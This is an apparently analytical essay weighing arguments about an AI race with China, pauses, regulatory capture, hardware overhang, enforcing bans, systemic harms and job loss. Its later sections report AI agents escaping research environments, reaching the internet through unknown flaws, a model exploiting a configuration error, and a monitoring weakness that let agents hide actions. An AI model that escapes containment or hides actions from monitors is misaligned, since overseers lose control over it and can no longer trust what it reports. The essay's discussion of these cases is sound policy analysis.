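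The argument can fail in two ways. First, s may be small for a country too. Fallout from Chernobyl drifted across much of Europe, and an engineered virus or an AI agent that copied itself from network to network could travel much further. In the hospital break-in described earlier, the hospital could as easily have been in another country. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly set these cases aside because they are discussing accidents with otherwise harmless applications, but people who fear a race worry about these cases most.

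The second is that G may be enormous. Suppose a government believes that skipping the checks would make it 5 percentage points more likely to win the race, and that it values winning at 1,000. That raises the benefit of skipping them by 50, to 60, which is now enough to justify the accidents at home. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that leaders in a conflict between great powers might reason this way. In April 2025 they saw no sign of it. The rhetoric about China was about building models, there was no matching rush to adopt AI haphazardly, and American state legislatures had introduced 700 AI bills in the previous year.

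The rhetoric was no calmer by March 2026, when, according to Fortune (2026), technology executives and members of Congress at the Hill and Valley Forum agreed that the AI race had become an existential battle, and China came up in nearly every session. A politician who sincerely thinks national survival is at stake will put a very high value on winning, so Andreessen's argument could help bring about the race that Narayanan and Kapoor consider unnecessary. The agreement at the forum doesn't prove that participants would accept unsafe adoption. A good test would be whether regulators start lowering their standards for AI in medicine or aviation because of China. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, aviation regulators still held AI to their existing standards.

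### What the comparison leaves out

They exclude military AI from the essay, saying it involves secret capabilities and needs deeper analysis. They also leave cyberattacks on foreign countries out of this argument and treat them as misuse. Both decisions are reasonable in an essay about ordinary technology, but they remove the parts of the rivalry where the comparison with nuclear power applies least.

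Suppose two navies use AI to detect incoming missiles, and each requires an officer to approve every shot, which takes twenty seconds. If one navy removes the officer, it can fire first. The other then has a strong reason to remove its officer as well, even if both admirals believe this makes an accidental war more likely. Each side hides its systems from the other, so neither can verify the other's promise to keep the officer. Here the careful competitor risks losing to the reckless one, and a mistake would harm both countries.

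Andreessen's argument is strongest here, because coming second in a war can be disastrous. But his advice also looks riskier, because a navy that installs unreliable AI sooner may be quicker to start a war by accident. His colleague Neuberger wants military doctrine on autonomy and human control to change now, before a disaster forces it to. Following her advice would mean spending some time on safeguards even in the part of the race where time matters most.

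Andreessen also recommends much more than military AI, and the navy's problem doesn't justify putting a chatbot in every school. He could argue that armies depend on rich economies and that wide use of AI makes a country richer. That seems right, but it is at least as good a reason to spread AI well, over many years, as to spread it fast.

### If China's AI is obedient too

In his essay for the 2023 debate, Pope suggests that regulation might on average make AI less centralised, because countries that are behind will probably regulate less and so catch up. They have less reason to regulate because they are further from building anything dangerous, and their people tend to be more hopeful about AI, according to an opinion poll he cites. He treats China as the exception. Its people are also very hopeful, but it is already ahead of most Western countries in AI, and it is powerful and extremely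 authoritarian. If Western rules shifted progress towards China, they might strengthen one of the governments best placed to misuse AI.

Pope judges each rule by whether it would concentrate power, and he says he doesn't want to use authoritarianism as an argument against all regulation. He shares one of Andreessen's fears but doesn't agree with his ranking of the dangers or his remedy.

In a long reply to Andreessen's essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel accepted that it would be bad for China to build powerful AI first. But he thought this was in large part because Chinese developers would probably give no thought to alignment. If he is right, racing China isn't enough, because an American AI that nobody can control would also be dangerous. Andreessen can't easily cite Chinese carelessness as a reason to hurry, since he denies that AI could escape control.

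One of Patel's readers took the opposite view of China. The reader argued that the Communist Party has more reason than a loosely regulated American company to make AI obedient, because it insists that AI conform to its political agenda. People should therefore worry that China will solve alignment first. This fits Andreessen's argument better than Patel's version does. It also fits Belrose and Pope's argument, because if alignment is easy, it will be easy for China too. But this doesn't make China the greatest danger, since misaligned AI could do more harm even if it is less likely.

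### What American officials fear

Andreessen's views now have more influence than they did in 2023. The notice for CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026) describes him as an adviser to the President, through the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations event said that until Anthropic announced Mythos, the Trump administration had seen AI as a normal technology that needed no regulation, partly on Andreessen's advice. (Narayanan and Kapoor use the same phrase, but they want regulators in each sector to supervise AI.)

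David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto czar until 2026, fears both that America will lose the AI race and that one group will use AI to control everyone else, and these fears are in tension. In 2025, he argued that competition between American companies helps America win the race and prevents an "Orwellian" outcome in which one model or faction rules everyone (Fortune, 2025). By May 2026, he was naming surveillance by a totalitarian government that suppresses dissent as the most credible risk of AI, ahead of rogue superintelligence, in an interview reported by Benzinga. In June he applied this fear to Washington, though his description could also describe Beijing. He objected to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for public ownership stakes in AI companies, warning that it could lead to a "central government AI" that could be turned against conservatives (Fortune, 2026).

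Sacks's two views are consistent because he thinks private competition protects Americans from their own government as well as from China's. But a government that believes it is in a battle for survival has a good excuse to draw close to its leading companies, and Sacks says this "corporate-government fusion" is already under way. The AI Now Institute argues that talk of an arms race helps American AI companies win government patronage. If so, fear of Chinese control could encourage a smaller version of that control in the United States.

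Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) also cautions that the idea of a race oversimplifies what the two countries want. Private investment drives American AI, while state planning drives China's. Chinese policymakers have strong reasons to build a chip industry that needs no foreign suppliers, and they might want one even if they never expected to have the best model.

### Talking to a rival

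The US and Chinese governments had planned their first talks devoted to AI by the time Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. Nathan Labenz recorded The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3* before the visit. In it, he complains that Americans seldom ask what their goal is in the contest with China. He would aim for a lasting peace, which he calls a "Pax Robotica".

An agreed channel for explaining AI incidents would be useful even if the United States and China keep racing. If a Chinese company's agents broke into an American hospital during a test, officials in Washington might take it for an attack by the Chinese state. A quick and credible explanation from Beijing could stop them from retaliating. The channel would not limit what either country builds, and Chinese officials might lie or not yet know what had happened.

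Narayanan and Kapoor say that international cooperation must play an important role in preventing a race. Andreessen's slogan leaves little room for cooperation, but his historical model, Reagan, built up America's armed forces and also signed a treaty with the Soviet Union in 1987 that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles. The two governments could verify that treaty by inspecting bases and counting missiles. An agreement on AI would be harder to verify because a copy of a model fits on a few disks.

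## Regulation and pauses counted as dangers

Several of these writers would oppose an agreement between the United States and China to hold AI back, even if the two countries could verify it, because they think restraint is itself dangerous. They give four reasons, which people often treat as one. Regulation could deprive us of AI's benefits, protect large companies from competition, or make AI itself more dangerous. Enforcing it could also require a government so powerful that nobody could ever remove it.

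A reader can accept one of these claims and reject the rest. A rule that hospitals must test diagnostic software might delay a useful product without creating a world government, while a strict global ban on AI might create one even if AI had few benefits to lose. Andreessen mostly writes about lost benefits and protected companies. Belrose thinks a pause would make AI more dangerous, and she and Barnett fear the power that a global pause would require. Lasting tyranny matters most for a ranking of dangers because it would be an existential catastrophe by definition, but it also depends on the most extreme policy.

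### Lives lost to delay

Andreessen followed his essay on AI with the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. In a passage that TechRadar reproduces, he writes that AI could prevent deaths from causes such as car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, so slowing AI down at all will cost lives. He calls the deaths that AI would have prevented "a form of murder".

The technology news site 404 Media accused him of fighting a strawman, and Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine. Few people do, but limits on training general-purpose models would probably slow some medical research, because medical researchers use those models too. Regulators have done this kind of harm before. In *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, claims that hundreds of thousands of people die because the US Food and Drug Administration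 takes so long to approve medicines. He is still willing to consider a similar agency for AI. He argues that regulation usually prevents the bad things and fails in a predictable way, by preventing a lot of good things too.

Fortune also asked about the lives that AI might end. As a rough comparison, if advanced AI would eventually prevent half of the world's 60 million or so deaths each year, a one-year pause would lead to 30 million deaths that AI could have prevented. That is nearly 0.4% of the world's 8 billion people. If the pause lowers the risk of human extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points, it saves more lives than are lost to the delay, even if we count only people alive today.

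Andreessen puts the risk of extinction at roughly zero, so for him delay has no benefit to weigh against its harms. Pope puts the risk below 1%, so a year's pause would have to remove at least 40% of it to be worthwhile. For Greenblatt, who puts the risk from misalignment at around 15%, removing 2.5% of that risk would be enough. Delay does real harm in all three cases, but that harm is a decisive argument against it only for someone who already thinks AI is very safe.

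In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) works through more careful models of this kind. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. On these terms, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. His conclusion differs somewhat from Andreessen's, because under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

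Two decades earlier, Bostrom had reached a very different result by counting everyone who might ever live, as Barnett recounts in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. By that count, a delay of more than ten million years could be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk by one percentage point. Barnett rejects several assumptions behind that figure, including that it would be no loss if other people painlessly replaced everyone now alive. So people who agree about every risk can still disagree about delay because they give different weight to future generations.

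### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen's other main argument is about regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. His example is Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely thought alcohol harmed people. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, benefited because the ban shut down their legal competitors. In his a16z essay, Andreessen says the bootleggers usually get what they want, even when the Baptists are right about the harm. He thinks the same thing is happening with AI.

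His recent example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Its supporters said it would deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but those banks are now much larger. This is only weak evidence, since the banks might have grown anyway. A better reason to worry is that many of the costs of regulation don't depend on a company's size. If a licence costs $5 million a year in tests and legal fees, a company with revenue of $50 billion spends 0.01% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million spends half. The start-up may have to close or sell itself to the larger company.

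Legislators can avoid much of this by applying a rule only to companies that spend a lot on training. Pope also worries about centralisation, but he would support regulation that helps small laboratories catch up with big ones. The argument from capture is therefore a good reason to look closely at who has to pay for a rule, but not to oppose all rules.

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist during the 2023 debate, has similarly argued that limits on open-weight models would leave a few companies in control of AI. A start-up that can download a strong model doesn't have to pay to train one, so a ban on such models could hurt it more than any licence fee. Meta was then publishing the weights of its own models, so it also stood to lose from a ban.

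In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* asks whether their motive was safety or strategy, since Anthropic and OpenAI were competing to dominate the market before selling shares to the public. Gabriela Ramos, in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, suspects that the proposals are partly an attempt to pre-empt government regulation. She welcomes a slowdown but doesn't want an industry-run body to decide which risks everyone else should take.

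Ramos and Andreessen both distrust companies that ask for rules. Andreessen concludes that governments should regulate less, while Ramos concludes that they should regulate more and keep the companies from running the process. The risk that companies will capture regulators isn't enough to show which of them is right, because companies can also profit from having no rules.

Andreessen proposes testing AI developers' sincerity by watching what they do and ignoring what they say. In 2023 this test supported him, because the people who warned of extinction kept building AI. It supports him less now that OpenAI has twice stopped training its most capable models. But a leading company loses less by slowing down if its rivals slow down too, so even a pause doesn't rule out a commercial motive.

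### Why Belrose thinks a pause would backfire

In her essay for the 2023 debate, Belrose argues that a pause would increase the danger it was supposed to reduce. Her argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

She first argues that people learn to align AI by trying a method on a real model, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it, and that a pause would have left them with nothing stronger than GPT-4. She thinks the field's history shows the risk of working without capable models. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose system to study, so they wrote theory, and in her view much of it was wrong in ways that still mislead people. Daniel Filan, a safety researcher, objected that Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* got some things right and anticipated the direction the field later took. Alexander also asked a few alignment researchers whether they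 needed better models, and they told him they still had plenty of work to do with GPT-4.

This part of Belrose's case is weaker now than it was in 2023, because a pause would leave researchers with much more to study. Today's agents can work for hours and have broken out of their test environments, so researchers have real examples of how an AI evades control. The economist Robin Hanson still makes a similar point in *AI Pause Regs Look Risky* (Overcoming Bias, September 2026). He says we mostly learn to control things by trying to control examples of them, and that there is little reason to expect dramatic progress soon. One of his readers replied that companies need time to apply the insights they have more than they need new ones, and guessed that foolish mistakes account for nearly half the risk of an unregulated race. If that is roughly right, a pause could make AI safer even if it produced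 no new discoveries.

Belrose's second argument is about hardware. Most proposals for a pause would stop companies from training larger models but let manufacturers keep improving chips. Going by the trend from 2006 to 2021, the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years. After a pause of t years, the same budget would therefore buy more computing power by a factor of:

2^(t/2.5)

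Ten years allow four doublings, so the factor is 16, and after twenty years it is 256. Belrose calls this stock of unused power a hardware overhang. If the pause ended all at once, companies would use the new hardware immediately, and AI might improve abruptly, the kind of fast takeoff she fears most.

The same formula gives a jump of only 15% after a six-month pause and 32% after a year, so the overhang is mainly an argument against long pauses. Even for a ten-year pause, its estimate may be too high, because chip companies now earn a great deal from AI training and might improve their products more slowly if governments banned much of it.

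It is also hard to reconcile with her main reason for expecting gradual progress, that a network's error falls slowly as computing power grows. With the exponent of 0.05 from the earlier example, 16 times as much computing power reduces the error by only about 13%. Belrose could reply that small reductions in error have often brought large gains in ability. That seems right, but it makes diminishing returns a weaker reason to expect that takeoff would be gradual without a pause.

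A newer proposal tries to prevent the overhang. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, describe it in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. They and more than twenty colleagues suggest a pause of about ten years during which manufacturers would make only "inference-only" chips, which run existing AI models efficiently but are impractical for training new ones. People could keep using their chatbots, and companies would not build up a stock of better training hardware. Manufacturers would probably still learn things that helped them make better training chips afterward, so the pause would reduce the overhang without removing it.

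Belrose also expects a pause to move AI work to places where it is done less carefully. Some developers would train models secretly on computers abroad, researchers who cared least about safety would join laboratories in countries without a pause, and their governments would invest more to get ahead. Alexander adds that the companies most concerned about safety are also the most likely to obey a pause.

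All this assumes that some major countries stay out of a pause, which Belrose in 2023 thought was by far the most likely case. Supporters of a pause say they aren't asking for one like that. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, Alexander invents a conversation in which one person keeps proposing a pause that the United States and China would both observe and verify, and the other keeps answering that America can't pause alone. Alexander's complaint is fair about much of the debate, but it doesn't show that China would agree. Belrose would reply that enforcing a pause in every important country requires something much more worrying.

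### What it would take to enforce a ban

Barnett is fairly uncertain about a brief pause and worries mainly about one that never ends. In 2023 he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. Some moratoriums end quickly, as the one on recombinant DNA research did in the 1970s. But the three-month shutdown of nuclear reactors that Germany ordered after the Fukushima accident in 2011 became part of a plan to give up nuclear power altogether.

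Barnett expects an AI pause to go the same way because nobody knows how to prove an AI system is safe. If people mainly fear an AI that hides its intentions, a good test result won't reassure them. The hardware overhang makes this worse, since each extra year of pause increases the jump in capabilities that would follow and gives governments another reason to wait. This also partly answers the objection to Belrose's arithmetic. A six-month pause would build up little unused hardware, but if Barnett is right, it might last longer.

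An indefinite pause would also have to cover the whole world. Barnett compares the problem to tax havens, which survive because countries that don't cooperate attract other countries' money. A country that ignored an AI pause might gain far more, and ignoring it would get cheaper over time. Barnett thinks people might eventually train human-level AI with about 10^24 calculations, which cost around $1 million in 2023. The price of computing halves every two to three years. If an international ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, the price would return to its earlier level after about three and a half halvings, or seven to ten years. Better training methods would bring the cost of training back down sooner.

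Governments could respond by monitoring more and more computers and suppressing research that made training cheaper. Barnett concludes, though he is uncertain, that maintaining a ban for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. He quotes Bostrom's scenario in which everyone has to wear a "freedom tag", a collar whose cameras and microphones send recordings to be checked for suspicious activity.

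Hanson reaches a similar conclusion from newer figures. He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years. A rule for all AI above a certain level of ability will therefore cover a fast-growing number of people. He also sees no clear line between AI and other software, so an agency set up to regulate a few companies might end up regulating most computers.

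Alexander thinks it is silly to worry that an AI ban would lead to world dictatorship. Climate treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or don't comply, and he expects voters to turn against an AI ban once it affects their laptops. David Manheim, who argued for a pause in the 2023 debate, pointed out that imperfect treaties often do some good and that none has led to global tyranny. The bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning have worked. Barnett replied to Alexander that a ban on AI can't allow exceptions, because it is no use banning AI in the United States if somebody can train it in Switzerland. He added that if such a ban is impossible, that is another reason not to campaign for it.

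This leaves out a treaty that works for fifteen years and then breaks down. Such a treaty would not need a police state, because it would end at about the point when enforcement became oppressive. The delay might still be useful. Barnett's estimate of 10% to 50% includes cases like this, so it is not the probability of tyranny.

In an exchange with Manheim, Belrose put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30% to 40% if a global pause actually worked, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment at 1% to 2%. This is the closest she comes to ranking two dangers, but the first figure assumes the success of a policy she expects to fail. If a global pause had a 5% chance of succeeding, the overall risk of tyranny from it would be 1.5% to 2%, about the same as her figure for misalignment.

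If her figure for tyranny is right, even someone who puts the risk of misalignment at 25% should oppose a global pause, because they would lose more than they gained even if the pause removed that risk completely. Critics would therefore do better to question her estimate of tyranny than to argue about alignment. Manheim questioned it by asking whether she meant a new international body with its own military powers or an ordinary treaty under which countries inspect one another. She gave some weight to the treaty but thought a global government would very likely be necessary.

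She may be right about a permanent ban, but a ten-year ban would be much less intrusive than a freedom tag. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so Fithian, Holliday and their colleagues could rely on inspecting factories instead of homes. They would need to deal with the training chips that already exist, and cheaper methods would probably defeat the scheme eventually. The scheme also has its own danger. Holliday says manufacturers could make the new chips run only approved models, and whoever approved the models would have the kind of power over everyone else's AI that Pope fears.

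Barnett agrees that a global AI catastrophe would be worse than a global police state, and would accept the police state if the catastrophe were clearly imminent. His objection to a ban therefore depends on his view that the evidence for catastrophe is still weak.

### Limiting access or limiting damage

Narayanan and Kapoor share some of these worries, but they don't oppose regulation in general. They object to nonproliferation, which includes licences to build powerful AI, bans on open-weight models, and the chip export controls discussed earlier. They doubt that anyone can enforce nonproliferation for long, and they argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that it would make society more fragile.

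If thousands of hospitals and banks rely on the same few models, an attacker who finds one flaw can use it against all of them. Computer worms spread this way in the 2000s because so many people used Microsoft Windows. A government that relies on keeping a dangerous model secret has no defense if someone steals it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that companies made responsible for safety may give their models more personal data and more authority to make safety decisions, which could create the powerful, autonomous AI that nonproliferation was supposed to prevent.

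Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks and limit the harm. For example, governments could require companies to report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and encourage software developers to use AI to find flaws. These policies would help even if the two are wrong about the future of AI. They admit that other resilience policies, such as promoting open models, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they recommend pursuing those cautiously and being ready to change course.

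However, a simple calculation supports nonproliferation. If everyone who holds a dangerous model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster with it, the chance of at least one disaster is about 5% with five holders and over 99% with 500. Resilience doesn't change these figures, but it can make each disaster smaller. Accepting more disasters in return for smaller ones is reasonable when the typical disaster is a stolen password, but would be terrible if a single disaster could kill most people. Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for resilience therefore depends on the claim that defences can contain the damage, which is more convincing for cybercrime than for engineered pandemics.

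Unlike Andreessen, Narayanan and Kapoor call the choice between regulation and innovation a "false tradeoff". Regulation can help a technology spread by making people confident enough to use it. A US law passed in 2000 made electronic signatures legally valid, which helped online commerce. In 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules for small drones, and the number of registered drones and certified pilots rose quickly.

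They do think badly designed rules can hold back useful AI. One of their examples is a rule that labels a whole field, such as hiring or insurance, "high-risk". An employer might use one AI program to reject applicants and another to turn scanned application forms into text. Such a rule could place the same burden on both programs, even though the first can keep someone from getting a job and the second is fairly harmless.

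### The pauses and laws of 2026

By late 2026 many more people were calling for restraint, as Barnett had expected. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* describes "Pacing the Frontier", a July letter in which thousands of AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development deliberately. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez went further with a bill to outlaw building more AI computing capacity in the United States.

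The Washington Free Beacon argues against a treaty on the grounds that the number of nuclear-armed states has risen from five to nine since countries ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Manheim would answer that there might be many more without the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Governments have not gone nearly as far as the campaigners. The United States and China have refused to slow AI through regulation. The European Union has postponed some of its rules, and companies now have until December 2027 or August 2028 to meet its requirements for high-risk AI, according to the National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). Narayanan and Kapoor might welcome the extra time if legislators used it to distinguish better between harmless and dangerous uses.

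This is some evidence against Barnett's view that restrictions tend to tighten. The chance of an indefinite pause seems to be towards the lower end of his range, although a serious accident could change that quickly. Illinois's new audit law provides little evidence about bans, because an audit doesn't stop anyone from training a model. It should be more useful as a test of Andreessen's claim about capture. If small developers close because they can't afford the auditors while large ones easily can, the law will support his claim better than Dodd-Frank does.

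The only actual pauses were voluntary and short. In August, OpenAI suspended some training of its most capable models for two weeks. According to the Russian magazine Profile, OpenAI continued training on a smaller scale to see how the models behaved and whether its new safeguards worked. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its most capable models would take about 20% as much computing power as the models used.

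OpenAI paused again in September after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

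These pauses barely test Belrose's predictions. By her formula, eleven days of hardware progress increase the computing power a dollar buys by less than 1%. In September OpenAI also suspended internal use of its frontier models, which may have delayed some alignment research, but not for long enough to seriously hamper it. No law forbade training, so nobody had a reason to hide it or move it abroad, and eleven days would have been too short to move a laboratory. Other companies could continue their work. A year-long legal ban in one large country would be a much better test, because researchers, companies and rival governments would have time to react.

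The pauses show that a company can stop training and use the time well. The fact that they ended doesn't count against Barnett, because he was writing about legislators, who lose little by leaving a ban in place, while OpenAI loses ground to its rivals every day it doesn't train.

OpenAI also had a fairly specific problem to fix, whereas a pause for the sake of alignment would have no obvious end. In *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, Jungpil Hahn complains that Anthropic wanted a global pause without saying what researchers would have to achieve before it could end, or who would check. Without those details, supporters of a pause have little to say to people who fear it will be permanent.

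Even OpenAI's narrower pause only partly settled the question of who checks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, had reviewed the company's internal systems earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

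## Inequality, job loss and weakened institutions

The harms that most worry Narayanan and Kapoor could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. OpenAI ended its September pause after fixing the flaws its agents had used to reach the internet, but fixes of that kind would not address these harms.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they list entrenched bias and discrimination, massive job losses in specific occupations, worse working conditions, rising inequality, concentration of power, loss of social trust, a polluted information ecosystem, the decline of the free press, democratic backsliding, mass surveillance and help for authoritarian governments. Their argument for ranking these systemic risks above catastrophic ones seems to be:

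1. People and organisations will use AI to advance their own interests.
2. If AI is normal technology, it will amplify the weaknesses a society already has and won't pursue aims of its own.
3. Earlier technologies did great social damage in this way.
4. If AI is normal technology, a catastrophe is unlikely.

These writers' main precedent is the Industrial Revolution. People moved to the cities in huge numbers, many of them worked in harsh conditions, and inequality grew. Machines did not have to malfunction for this to happen. The period also had large political effects, giving rise to industrial capitalism and then, in response, to socialism and Marxism.

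The Industrial Revolution is good evidence that a useful technology can do enormous harm while people control it, but not that such harm matters more than a catastrophe. That second claim depends on the fourth premise, which is less secure for misuse than for misalignment. A terrorist who designs a virus with an obedient AI is also using a tool for his own ends. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this, and elsewhere in the essay they mention terrorism and cyberwarfare alongside "extractive capitalistic practices that magnify inequalities", which they call the most common case. Their ranking therefore holds only if defences against misuse work fairly well.

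### Slow damage that ends in collapse

Narayanan and Kapoor compare their change of emphasis to the distinction Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws between decisive and accumulative risks in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, that causes human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions, each of which leaves society less able to cope with the next, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

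She illustrates it with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made reasonable public debate almost impossible, and people censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

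Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic does show that a shock can spread around the world within weeks, but it doesn't show that the damage would be permanent, since most of the harm to trade and employment turned out to be reversible.

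Narayanan and Kapoor say her account still relies heavily on attackers, whereas they are concerned with "the current path of capitalism". Unlike her, they think the harms are unlikely to be existential, though extremely serious. Could a story like hers end as badly without the cyberattack?

### When a country could no longer recover

In a hypothetical country, insurers, banks and call centres replace half of their office staff with AI over ten years. Many who lose their jobs cancel their newspaper subscriptions, and local shops stop advertising, so the newspapers close. Nobody then reports that the interior ministry has bought software that identifies people in crowds, or that the police are using it on former bank clerks who protest. After a few arrests the protests shrink, so politicians feel less pressure to help the unemployed, and employers feel less pressure to treat their remaining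 staff well.

Each problem makes the others worse, and a simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose the layoffs do damage D, and each round of damage causes another round g times as large. If g is less than 1, the total is:

D / (1 − g)

With g at 0.5, the total damage is twice the original. At 0.9 it is ten times the original, and at 0.95 it is twenty times. A slight weakening of the press or courts can therefore make the same layoffs far more damaging in a society close to the threshold of 1. Nobody knows how to measure g for a real country, and Kasirzadeh leaves it to other research to find the critical thresholds.

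Even above the threshold, the damage might not be permanent. New industries might hire the clerks. Someone could start another newspaper, though its reporters would need years to find sources and win readers' trust. A new government could switch off the surveillance software.

The last of these depends on whether people can still replace the government. The situation would be irreversible if the ministry could find and jail anyone who organised against it, and if it needed so few human police and officials that their refusal to obey no longer mattered. The country would then have the lasting tyranny that Pope fears. This would not be an existential catastrophe unless other countries became lasting tyrannies too or fell under its control.

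Narayanan and Kapoor claim that systemic risks are unlikely to be existential. This is plausible for inequality and job losses, because people can still demand something better. It is less plausible for mass surveillance and authoritarianism, which they also list as systemic risks and which can take that ability away. They could reply that this is why their resilience policies begin with the free press and fair labour markets. That is a sensible place to begin, but a government that benefits from a weak press has little reason to adopt those policies.

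### Andreessen on jobs

Andreessen denies that AI will cause mass unemployment. In his a16z essay, he blames the fear on the "lump of labour fallacy", the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do, so that any work a machine does is lost to people. His argument runs as follows:

1. AI lets businesses produce more with less.
2. Prices therefore fall.
3. Customers spend the money they save on other things.
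4. Businesses hire people to produce those things.

For example, suppose AI cuts the price of preparing a family's tax return from $500 to $100, and the family spends the $400 it saves on having a bathroom tiled. An accountant loses some work and a tiler gains some. Andreessen adds that wages will rise, because employers compete for workers whom technology has made more productive.

History mostly supports him. He notes that people predicted mass unemployment from outsourcing in the 2000s and from automation in the 2010s, yet by late 2019 the world had more jobs, at higher wages, than ever. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that didn't exist in 1940.

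Andreessen goes further and claims that this would happen even if AI replaced all existing human labour. He argues that prices would fall almost to zero, demand would soar, and entrepreneurs would hire "as many people and AI as they could". He doesn't explain why they would need people. If a robot can tile the bathroom better and more cheaply than a tiler, the family's $400 creates work for a robot. Demand for new products creates jobs for people only while there is something that they do better than machines, or that customers want a person to do.

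Narayanan and Kapoor give a better reason to expect that people will still have work. Once AI can do a task cheaply, the task loses much of its economic value, and people move to tasks that AI can't yet do. They expect more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI. They write that human labour could still be needed even if AI eventually does everything people do today.

Narayanan and Kapoor, like Andreessen, expect people to stay in control of AI, and neither side predicts an economy without jobs. They disagree about what markets do for the people who lose out. Andreessen expects a market economy to produce rising wages and new work if governments let it "function normally". Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to produce exploitation and inequality as well, as it has before. Both could be right about the same country. The number of jobs may recover completely while an accountant who loses her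 job at 55, with no experience in a trade such as tiling, never earns as much again.

The claim about wages also depends on which tasks AI takes over. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) mentions an argument by economists David Autor and Neil Thompson that automating the simple parts of a job can raise its pay, while automating the expert parts can lower it. If AI did the accountant's filing, he could spend more time on difficult cases and charge more. If it handled the difficult cases, many more people could do his job and compete with him.

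### Who gets the money

Andreessen also rejects the idea that AI's owners will take all the gains. He argues that they make the most money by selling to as many people as possible, so they will compete to cut prices until everyone can afford AI, and customers will get most of the value. His example is Tesla, which began with an expensive sports car and used the profits to develop cheaper models.

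Andreessen is right that companies have good reason to sell AI widely, and many already offer a free version. But selling a product to everyone doesn't give everyone a share in the company. He says Elon Musk became the richest man in the world by following this plan. That example undercuts his argument about inequality, because it shows that millions of people can get a better car while wealth becomes more concentrated.

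He could reply that poor people should care more about what they can afford than about how rich Musk is. That is a reasonable view of living standards, but it doesn't address the worry that very rich people can buy newspapers or influence politicians. Inequality could contribute to the other items on Narayanan and Kapoor's list in this way.

Andreessen blames inequality on sectors that resist new technology, particularly housing, education and health care, and thinks AI could reduce inequality if governments allowed it into them. Cheap tutoring and medical advice would probably help poor families most. Housing costs would be harder to lower, since much of the price of a house in an expensive city is the price of the land.

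### Jobs lost before jobs gained

The spread of computers is a useful test because there is good data on it and enough time has passed to see the results. In Esposito and Zhang's comparison of American firms from 1982 to 1998, new firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost a net of about 0.96 million a year. By 1998, firms founded in 1978 or later employed 42% of workers.

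These figures fit Andreessen's claim that new businesses create new work, but new firms always create some jobs, and most of these had nothing to do with computers. Esposito and Zhang therefore also compare industries by how exposed they were to automation. By 1982, existing firms in the more exposed industries had already fallen behind. New firms there seem to have made up some of the difference by 1998, but that estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

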